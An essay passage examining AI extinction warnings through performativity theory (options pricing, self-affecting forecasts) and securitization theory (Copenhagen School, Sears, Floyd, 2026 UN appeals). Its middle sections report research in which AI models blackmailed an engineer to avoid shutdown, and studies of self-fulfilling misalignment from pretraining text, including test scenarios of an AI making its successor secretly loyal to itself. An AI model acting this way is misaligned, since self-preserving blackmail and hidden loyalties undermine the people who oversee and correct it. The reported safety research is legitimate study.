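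Blix and Glimmer give three examples. AI produces political propaganda in bulk, and it does this well because propaganda doesn't have to be true. The US State Department uses AI to search for foreign students whose visas it might cancel. The software makes mistakes, but if the aim is to frighten people into silence, mistakes help, since anyone might be next. Employers can use the mere possibility of replacing workers with AI to hold down wages. The tool doesn't have to match a skilled worker, just as cheap furniture doesn't have to last to drive better furniture out of the shops. An announcement that AI will soon do everyone's job may be an advertisement to investors, but Blix and Glimmer point out that workers hear it as a threat.

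An investor may take an extinction warning as a sign that the product is powerful, while a legislator takes it as a reason to restrict the product and a young researcher takes it as a reason to change careers. An analyst who labels the warning "promotion" has considered only the investor. Whether companies gain on balance depends on how all these people respond, which an analyst cannot learn from the warning's wording.

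Blix and Glimmer make a technical claim themselves, that current models cannot think, plot or scheme. They offer little evidence for it beyond a philosophical argument that models cannot tell words from the world. Their case about wages and visas doesn't need the claim, since a government or an employer can do harm with a tool that has no goals of its own. But the extinction argument depends on the way capable systems pursue goals, so the claim, if true, would count heavily against it. Researchers can investigate the claim by putting models in situations where deception would help them and recording what they do.

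## Performativity: how talk about a risk changes the risk

People who act on an extinction warning can change the danger it describes. A government that believes the warning may make AI safer, while an entrepreneur who takes it as proof of the technology's power may build AI sooner. STS scholars call such effects performativity. They developed the idea mainly by studying financial markets, where they could compare a model's predictions with actual prices before and after traders began to use it.

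### From Austin's bets to MacKenzie's grades

The word comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* appeared in 1962. Austin began by separating statements that report a fact, such as "the door is open", from utterances that perform an action. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet by saying so. The utterance may misfire if nobody accepts the bet, but it isn't true or false.

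Austin then gave up the distinction, because a person who says that the door is open is also doing something, such as informing or reminding. As the philosopher Ortmann explains in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, Austin replaced it with several things a speaker can do with a single sentence. Take an epidemiologist who announces that each infected person is infecting more than one other:

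- She utters words with a meaning (a locutionary act).
- In uttering them she warns the government, because her listeners share conventions about what counts as a warning (an illocutionary act).
- By uttering them she may cause people to stay at home (a perlocutionary act), though no convention obliges them to.

Security scholars took up the illocutionary act, while the sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie, who applied Austin's word "performative" to economics, were mostly interested in effects like people staying at home. In his 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie set out four grades of performativity. Each has a counterpart for extinction warnings.

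| Grade | In economics | For an extinction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Traders or regulators use a theory, formula or data set | A politician quotes the warning |
| Effective | Their use of it affects the economy | A government pays for research because of it |
| Barnesian | Their use of it makes the economy more like the description | Rival companies hurry and skip safety tests |
| Counterperformative | Their use of it makes the economy less like the description | Engineers look for a dangerous fault and repair it |

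"Barnesian" refers to Barry Barnes, co-founder of the Strong Programme, who had written about beliefs that people make true by acting on them.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki objected that this was no longer Austin's idea. Saying "I bet" in the right circumstances is making a bet, whereas a theory can only cause traders to behave differently. Ortmann replied that Austin also counted causing things by speaking as a way of doing things with words. Mäki's distinction is still useful for AI, because nobody can make humanity extinct just by announcing it. Anyone who claims that a warning raised the danger has to trace the causes that link the two.

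### Black–Scholes before and after the crash

MacKenzie's main example is a formula for pricing options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a preset price, and so protects her if the share falls. The formula for its price is

P = K·e^(−rT)·N(−d₂) − S·N(−d₁),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

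S is the share's present price, K the preset price, T the number of years left and r the interest rate. N(x) is the chance that a quantity following the standard bell curve falls below x. The volatility σ measures how much the share price fluctuates. A put with one year left is worth about 5.57 dollars if S and K are both 100 dollars, the interest rate is 5 percent and volatility is 20 percent.

Black and Scholes assumed that share prices move without sudden jumps, that volatility stays constant and that trading costs nothing. Under these assumptions, a trader could copy the put by keeping some cash and selling N(−d₁) borrowed shares, adjusting the number as the price moved. An option should cost the same as its copy, because otherwise someone could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

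The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year, and prices there took years to match the formula. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the formula succeeded because the market changed to fit its assumptions and because traders used it, not because it described patterns that already existed. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders took into the trading pit. Traders could sell options priced above the sheet's figures and buy those priced below them, and these trades pushed prices towards the formula.

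The economist Mark Rubinstein tested how well the formula matched actual option prices. Volatility is the one quantity in the formula that nobody can look up, but an economist can use the formula to calculate the volatility that an option's actual price implies. If the formula is right, options on the same share with different preset prices should all imply the same volatility. By the mid-1980s, the implied volatilities were almost identical.

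The long delay supports MacKenzie and Millo, because a formula that simply described the market would have fitted from the start. But cheaper trading would have improved the fit even if nobody had used the formula, so its use can't explain all of the improvement. Not every formula would have done as well, either. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that MacKenzie himself calls it a "crude claim" that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. Traders who relied on a bad formula would have sold options too cheaply and lost money.

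In the 1980s investment funds began to use the theory for "portfolio insurance". They wanted the protection of a put on all their shares and copied it by selling contracts tied to a share index. With the numbers in the example above, the formula requires a fund to have sold the following amounts:

| Share price (dollars) | Sold, out of every 100 shares held |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36 |
| 90 | 57 |
| 80 | 78 |

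One fund can do this without disturbing the market. When many do it, their sales push the price down, and they all have to sell again. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. In a column reproduced by Today in the Markets, MacKenzie describes the falls as "grotesquely unlikely" on the model's assumptions and thinks portfolio insurance probably made them worse. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the crash as their main example of traders undermining a model by hedging with it. Portfolio insurance was not the only cause, since shares also fell steeply in countries where few funds used it.

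When Rubinstein repeated his tests after the crash, option prices no longer fit the formula. Options with different preset prices now implied different volatilities, a pattern traders call the volatility skew. The formula had become more accurate partly because traders used it to spot mispriced options, and it then became less accurate partly because large funds used it to decide when to sell.

### What the statement is about

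Ortmann finds MacKenzie's grades hard to apply because traders are part of the market. They can't adopt a formula without changing the market at least a little, so generic performativity can't be distinguished from effective performativity. He proposes three kinds of performativity instead. A statement is generically performative if it has any effect at all, as when astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet, which changed textbooks but not Pluto. It is reflexively performative if it affects the thing it describes in a way that bears on whether it is true. For example, an economist who announces that a bank is unstable may start a panic that makes it so. A statement is constitutive if uttering it creates the thing it refers to, as with "I resign!"

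To use these categories, an analyst has to decide whether a statement is about what will happen or what would happen under some condition. Ortmann gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that exercise would lengthen his life. Her statement stays true if he ignores it, because it concerns what would happen if he exercised. Among extinction warnings, "There is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone" is a claim about what will happen, and people's responses to it can affect the outcome. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is conditional. If governments read the book and banned superintelligence, extinction would become less likely, but this would not change whether the conditional is true.

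In *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines*, Caliskan, MacKenzie and two colleagues ask what a statement changes. They examined 3,532 works with "performativity" in the title and sorted the changes into four groups: devices, actors, representations and networks. An extinction warning might lead to a reporting threshold for large models (a device), turn a physics student into a safety researcher (an actor), popularise the term p(doom) (a representation) or bring companies and governments together (a network). The list helps an analyst look beyond headlines, but any of these changes could leave the danger as it was.

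### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Two 1954 papers examined forecasts that change what they predict. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the one behind. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about economic forecasts, such as price predictions. Both papers concluded that a correct public forecast is still possible if the forecaster knows how people will react and their reaction has no sudden jumps.

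Suppose a forecaster announces that a catastrophe has probability *p*, and that people's response makes the true probability *f*(*p*). Her forecast is correct only if

*p* = *f*(*p*).

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. On a graph of *f*(*p*), it is a point where the curve meets the diagonal line on which the true probability equals the announced one. Because a probability can't be below 0 or above 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If *f* has no jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere.

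Announcing a risk can lower or raise it, as two invented examples show. Here *p* is the announced risk and *f*(*p*) is the true risk that results, so a forecast is correct when *p* = *f*(*p*). In the first example, people respond with precautions, and *f*(*p*) = 0.30 − 0.25*p*. Setting *p* equal to *f*(*p*) gives 1.25*p* = 0.30, so the correct forecast is 0.24. In the second, people respond by racing to build the technology, and *f*(*p*) = 0.10 + 0.4*p*. Then 0.6*p* = 0.10, and the correct forecast is about 0.17. If saying nothing has the same effect as announcing zero, publishing the correct forecast lowers the true risk from 0.30 to 0.24 in the first example and raises it from 0.10 to about 0.17 in the second.

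| Announced risk | True risk if people take precautions | True risk if people race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or silence) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.17 | 0.26 | **0.17** |
| 0.24 | **0.24** | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A forecaster facing the racers might calculate that the risk is 0.10 if everyone keeps quiet, and publish that figure. Publishing it spurs the race, which raises the risk to 0.14. If she corrects her forecast to 0.14, the risk rises to 0.156. Further corrections make her forecast more accurate, but they also push the risk towards 0.17.

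The table also shows why someone who cares only about reducing the danger might be tempted to mislead. If people respond to warnings by taking precautions, she would do best to announce that catastrophe is certain, and if they respond by racing, to deny any risk. Either deception works only while people believe her. Once they suspect her of exaggerating or hiding things, *f* will change.

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. A government might ignore forecasts below 20 percent, leaving the risk at 30 percent, but act on forecasts of 20 percent or more, cutting the risk to 10 percent. Every forecast below 20 percent would then be too low, and every other forecast would be too high. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, 30 percent if the government does nothing and 10 percent if it acts. Both are correct whatever the government decides.

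Nobody knows what *f* looks like for AI. Some people respond to warnings by taking precautions and others by racing, and there is only one history from which to estimate the balance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related complaint about recent scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control to AI. He says they include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that limits it, such as people noticing what is happening and resisting. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI may cause great upheavals before the machines exist.

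The fixed-point model also doesn't show whether the danger is real. If no AI could ever overthrow humanity, *f*(*p*) would be zero whatever anybody announced and however people reacted.

### Warnings that helped to start a race

Several leading AI companies exist partly because their founders took the danger seriously. In May 2015, a few months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its declared purpose.

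The founders believed that somebody would build the technology anyway, so it seemed better for careful people to build it. But each new company gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which leaves every company with less time to test its systems. Yudkowsky did not want this and now calls for a halt, so his case also shows that a warning can have the opposite of its intended effect.

There is good evidence that the warnings influenced the founders. Altman's 2015 email became public only through a lawsuit, so he was not writing it for customers. His later remark about Yudkowsky is less reliable because it was partly a taunt. It is harder to show that the warnings increased the danger, because that depends on what would have happened without them. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google would still have had enormous computing power and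 a commercial reason to use it. Without OpenAI, powerful models might have arrived a few years later, or companies in China might have taken the lead. A delay of a few years could have mattered a great deal if safety researchers had used it well, but nobody can measure it.

Critics who blame the warnings for a dangerous race also need to say which danger they mean. Hurried companies may release unreliable products or gather too much power, and critics can object to this even if they think extinction is impossible. But if they mean that the race makes extinction more likely, they have accepted that AI could cause it.

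### Warnings that lead to repairs

A smaller warning had the opposite effect. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of trials. Anthropic then changed its training, and its *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test. In MacKenzie's terms the finding was counterperformative, because engineers acted on it and it stopped being true of new Claude models, though it remains true of Opus 4.

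Improving a model's test results did not always fix the underlying problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations much like the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the values behind the decision, it fell to 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice produced the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. A company can therefore respond to a warning by training away the behaviour that prompted it while leaving much of the danger in place.

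The episode is a clear case of a published warning that led to safety work, with measurements before and after. But blackmail in a made-up scenario is very different from extinction, and Anthropic says aligning highly intelligent models is still an unsolved problem.

### Warnings as training data

Extinction warnings may also affect AI systems directly, because language models learn from text that includes these warnings. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet (pretraining), then teach it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If the pretraining text is full of descriptions of AIs deceiving people and seizing power, a model playing the part of an AI might do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

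In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Each version learned from roughly 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and only the material about AI differed. One version got ordinary internet text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, which affected about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

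The team then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which would serve an AI's own survival, power or goals. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' aims or secretly loyal to its own. Some questions came from articles about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the same situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the team could use them to check whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

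| Material about AI in the training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI made this model choose worse, but the researchers removed far more than extinction warnings, including neutral discussion and science fiction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the warnings contributed. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs came closer to testing the effect of frightening text. These documents raised the rate of bad choices by six points in the situations they covered and not at all on the textbook questions, although they came to more than five billion tokens, far more than any campaigner could write. The good examples had a much larger effect,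 which extended beyond the situations they covered.

Post-training complicates the result. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that post-training discouraged. But when the team added the bad examples only late in training, some of the harm remained after post-training. The Alignment Forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that further training on harmless material made the models drift back towards their earlier rates. The team had the resources for only one training run per version, and the test asked models to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

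Larger companies have followed this up with mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, either good or bad, and then training it to reason. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents made no consistent difference, and both models did at least as well as one that had seen neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three models were indistinguishable on average.

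Anthropic had more success. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail came mainly from what the model had learned in pretraining. Part of their evidence was that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training the model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In further experiments, such gains lasted through later training. The results may differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic's later training was aimed at preventing harm, while OpenAI used mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks with no safety training.

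According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Adding good stories reduced it, but this supports their explanation only indirectly, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause. The team also suspected science fiction more than safety researchers' warnings.

AI Futures Project has been told that stories like its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI escapes human control, could come true by entering the training data. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training matters more, that one more story makes little difference, and that worried developers can change the data instead of asking everyone to keep quiet. The second argument covers a single story, but not everything ever written about dangerous AI. The third is stronger,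 since Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a member of the team said they did not expect to recommend removing text about AI risk, because models would then understand the subject much less and give policymakers worse advice.

If training text shapes models in this way, that lends some support to the extinction argument's premise about misaligned goals, because these models picked up bad tendencies that no developer had chosen. Anyone who wants people to stop warning about AI because the warnings might turn it against humanity already believes that this could happen.

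### Judging a warning afterwards

In March 2020 epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of Covid-19 if nobody took precautions. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, and far fewer people died that spring. Some commentators concluded that the model had been wrong, but the estimate was for an epidemic without precautions, which never happened. To test it, one would have to examine the model's assumptions about how the virus spread or find a place that took no precautions.

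A heeded extinction warning would be as hard to judge as the Y2K warnings. In the invented example where people take precautions, the warning lowers the risk from 30 to 24 percent, so humanity would probably survive either way. Survivors couldn't tell from the outcome whether the forecaster had been right or whether her warning had made any difference.

Engineers can test whether a particular fault would have persisted without a fix. When Anthropic trained a model without the new documents, it blackmailed people in 65 percent of trials, so the problem was still there when nobody prevented it. Nobody can rerun history without the extinction warnings, but records of such tests would help to interpret a decade without a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence against the warnings if developers had kept finding and repairing dangerous tendencies. It would be much stronger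 evidence if they had searched hard in ever more capable systems, taken no precautions and still found nothing.

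## Securitization: how an issue becomes an existential threat

Scholars of international relations say an issue is securitized when someone presents it as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures, and others accept it as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government presented terrorism as a threat to the nation's survival, then held suspects without trial, expanded surveillance and went to war. Traffic accidents kill far more people, but governments deal with them through speed limits and seat belts. Anthropic's engineers also worked within their company's ordinary routine when they responded to the blackmail tests. But a warning that AI could kill everyone seems an obvious candidate for securitization, since few aims could outrank humanity's survival.

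### The Copenhagen School's scheme

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Because Buzan and Wæver worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, people call their approach the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains its main parts:

- The securitizing actor declares that something is in mortal danger. This is usually a person or group with authority, such as a minister.
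- The existential threat is the danger the actor describes.
- The referent object is the thing that the actor says must survive, such as a state, an economy, a religious community or a species.
- The audience consists of the people the actor has to convince.
- The exceptional measures are steps that normal rules would forbid or delay, such as suspending civil rights.

The Copenhagen School asks how people came to agree that a threat was real and what that agreement allowed them to do, whereas older security scholars had mostly asked whether the threat was real. In the 1990s, other scholars wanted to treat poverty and the environment as security issues to give them more weight. Wæver took his approach partly because he feared that the language of security would bring secrecy and a search for enemies into areas where governments needed open debate. He and his colleagues usually preferred "desecuritization",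 which means returning an issue to ordinary politics.

They also distinguished a securitizing move, which is only an attempt, from a successful securitization, which requires the audience to accept the threat. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the theory, quotes their test of acceptance, which is that the argument must gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and objects that nobody knows how to measure resonance. Some researchers look for a change of policy instead. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, the security scholar Rita Floyd separates "rhetorical" securitization, in which an audience merely consents, from full securitization, in which someone with power also changes their behaviour.

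A speaker may also face several audiences. Paul Roe, another security scholar, found that Tony Blair failed to win over the British public before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but won a vote in Parliament. Parliament's formal support was enough to go to war without the public's moral support. Alarmed voters can't shut down an AI laboratory themselves, so someone studying extinction warnings has to say whose agreement counts.

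### Why states fail to protect humanity

In *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) extended the theory to macrosecuritization, their term for organising many smaller security issues around one very large danger. The Cold War is a standard example, because governments around the world fitted their local conflicts into it. An extinction warning is an attempt at macrosecuritization with humanity as the referent object. Buzan and Wæver thought such attempts would struggle because a person who speaks for humanity has trouble finding an audience, whereas states can easily present one another as threats.

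The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on this difficulty. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces his summary. He argued that the outcome depends on the great powers because no world government can act for humanity. Their leaders may agree on extraordinary action if they think mainly about the survival of humanity, but if they think mainly about national survival, each fears its rivals more than the common danger. Sears expected the result to depend on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence, and what leaders believed about the threat.

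He examined attempts to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its programme.

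Rivalry may not be the whole explanation. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and adds that in the 1940s people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and found it hard to give up. AI could follow the same path if companies, armies and hospitals come to depend on it while experts are still arguing about extinction.

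Sears could call these cases failures only because he took the threats to be real. If AI cannot endanger humanity, a government is right to decline emergency measures against extinction.

### Who would act for humanity?

Sears proposed "existential security", a policy framework that puts the survival of humankind first. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) accept that he asked an important question but worry about his answer. Their criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Tom Hobson worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

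Hobson and Corry's main concern is who would decide what humanity needs. Colonial powers often claimed to act for humanity or civilisation while treating many people as "savages" who did not fully belong to it. Hobson and Corry fear that "a global security elite" could now use the same language to pursue the interests of the strongest states.

They also object that Sears treats risks as threats. A threat is close and has a fairly direct cause, such as an army at the border. A risk is a condition that might lead to harm later. Emergency powers aimed at an army can end when the army leaves, but powers aimed at everything that might someday cause a catastrophe have no natural end. They point to a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed surveillance of nearly everyone as one possible way to stabilise a world where small groups could easily build devastating weapons.

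How far this applies to AI depends on what people need to build a dangerous system. If they need a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, inspectors could watch a limited number of sites and leave everyone else alone. If a later method worked on a home computer, inspectors could hardly prevent its use without searching homes. Hobson and Corry's warning is therefore a good reason to act while the equipment needed is still rare, and to put legal limits on the inspectors.

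### Floyd's requirement that the threat be real

Rita Floyd wanted to know when securitization is morally acceptable. Her 2019 book *The Morality of Security* adapts the tradition of just war theory, which sets conditions for going to war. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, lists five conditions for starting to use exceptional measures:

1. Just reason: an objective existential threat must exist, meaning a danger that is sufficiently likely to destroy the referent object or its essential character.
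2. Just referent: the thing under threat must deserve protection. Human beings always do, but a state does only if it meets basic human needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. Right intention: the securitizing actor must sincerely aim to protect it.
4. Proportionality: the expected good must exceed the expected harm.
5. Chance of success: exceptional measures must be more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.

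The other conditions can be met only if the first is. Floyd writes that "only real threats can justify the kind of rule breaking" that securitization involves. She thus reopens a question the Copenhagen School set aside, which is whether the threat is real. A scholar can describe how AI became a security issue without deciding whether it is dangerous, but she needs some view of the danger to call the response excessive.

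Ian Loader, a criminologist who discussed the book in the same symposium, sees this gap in studies of both securitization and moral panics. He says scholars trace who spread the fear and what powers the police gained, but leave readers to infer that the fear was exaggerated. He credits Floyd with trying to replace "critique by insinuation" with an argument. Critics who use "securitization" as an accusation against extinction warnings also need to supply an argument.

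The third condition gives motives a limited role. Suppose an executive calls for emergency controls on AI only because they would ruin his competitors. By Floyd's standard, he acts unjustly even if the danger is real. A scientist who sincerely wants to protect people could make the same proposal and meet the condition.

Floyd judges by the evidence available at the time and does not require certainty. Chapter 3 of her book, *Just Initiation of Securitization* (Floyd, 2019), discusses acting before a threat has fully formed. People who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent and at 50 percent could both accept her conditions and still disagree about whether the danger is likely enough. Those who think it is must also show that their remedy would work better than ordinary regulation. A ban in one country might fail this test if companies could move abroad.

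Roe objects that Floyd's idea of security is too narrow. To deal with burglary, the police can arrest burglars, homeowners can fit alarms, or the town can open youth centres that offer young people a better future. All three improve security, but only the arrests resemble the harsh measures Floyd has in mind. Floyd replies that she began with the most harmful measures because they most need justification.

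Roe also argues that the Copenhagen School was mainly concerned with how governments make decisions, whereas Floyd looks at what the decisions do. For example, a parliament can pass a harsh law after months of debate. Floyd doubts that the process and the outcome can be separated so neatly. The disagreement matters for AI because many people who warn of extinction want governments to adopt a drastic restriction through an ordinary treaty.

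Loader doubts that leaders in an emergency will consult a list of moral conditions. Floyd answers that even during Covid-19, two weeks passed in Britain between the first advice that people with symptoms stay at home and a legally binding lockdown. Governments have had over three years to consider AI since the 2023 extinction statement. Floyd's later book, *The Duty to Secure* (2024), asks when securitizing a real threat becomes a duty. She had already argued in the symposium that it does when ordinary politics has failed to deal with the threat. If she is right, governments can do wrong by leaving a real danger to ordinary politics for too long, as well as by declaring an emergency over an imaginary one.

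### Saving humanity or beating China

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 texts by American government bodies, technical experts and news media. They marked passages with codes such as "regulation" and "adversary", counted the codes, and sorted the texts by three ways of talking about a danger.

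| Way of talking | What the speaker describes | What it justifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to something that must survive | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Report of the National Security Commission on AI |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | President Biden's 2023 executive order |
| Ordinary politics | A problem that people can manage | Trade-offs with other goals | A 2024 State Department speech |

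"Regulation" accounted for 20.3 percent of the codes in the executive order and 3.3 percent in the commission's report, while "militarization" accounted for 1.6 and 10.7 percent. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that each institution's job influenced its language, although they found that most of the threat-based documents came from President Trump's first term.

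Most of the scientists and technical organisations in the study spoke of danger to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the 2023 extinction statement as threat-based macrosecuritization because it warns of extinction and compares AI with nuclear war. Their own definitions make this doubtful. The statement names no enemy, refers to "mitigating the risk" and proposes no measures, exceptional or otherwise. It also compares AI with pandemics, which governments handle mostly through routine public health work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify statements by another group of scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, as risk-based, although these also mention existential risks. Counting words can identify a securitizing move but cannot show whether an audience accepted it.

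Other texts in the study present the nation or its allies as the thing in danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wrote in 2024 about protecting the "free world" from rivals such as China. That year, a commission that advises Congress recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Both camps call AI a matter of survival but recommend very different responses.

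| | Humanity in danger | The nation in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | AI that nobody can control | A rival that gets the most powerful AI first |
| Main audience | The great powers together | One country's legislators and defence officials |
| Typical measures | Shared limits, inspections, a halt | Faster development, secrecy, export controls |

When AI Now complains that extinction warnings encourage an arms race, it assumes that fear for humanity turns into fear of China. A general who hears that AI might overpower humanity may indeed decide that his country needs it first. But a critic has to show that officials reasoned this way, because they could instead have learned to fear Chinese AI from defence reports that never mentioned extinction.

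Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that the national version could lead a government to bomb a rival's data centres if it expected the rival to gain an unbeatable lead. They also find cases in which national fears could protect everyone. If the United States made companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to keep them from spreading to its enemies, which made the world safer.

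Both researchers worked for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study. They recommend that governments take the dangers seriously but handle them through ordinary regulation where possible. An organisation that studies such risks has an interest in governments taking them seriously, though this doesn't change the word counts.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that the idea of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy and locking in political choices. In 2024 the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable. State legislators passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

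These examples show that people who warn of extinction gained access to lawmakers, but not that they obtained exceptional measures. Testing and liability are ordinary parts of business law. The veto and President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order also suggest that the political choices were easy to undo. Bareis and colleagues also claim that the ties between Marc Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen is a strange example, because he ridicules the fear of extinction and campaigns against rules based on it.

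### Two appeals in November 2026

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about accidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

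Guterres asked for regulation, not emergency powers, although he comes closer than most people to being an official spokesman for humanity and his one-year deadline was urgent by the standards of diplomacy. The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because their makers were held to account, and that AI should meet the same standard (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Few people think the strict rules for airlines and drug companies suspend normal politics.

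The summit's participants urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control, which does treat humanity as the referent object. They also proposed shared pools of computer chips to give more countries access to computing power. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, the summit combined the language of risk with the ordinary politics of development.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, fell short of what Guterres had asked for, but its signatories did commit themselves to some measures. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set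 no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, so the Call lacked the agreement between great powers that Sears thought necessary.

Neither appeal amounts to an exceptional measure. Guterres cannot compel governments to act, and the promises made in Paris leave companies free to keep building more powerful systems. In September, President Trump had brought leading AI executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). At most, the two appeals were securitizing moves, and Guterres's language fits risk management better than securitization.

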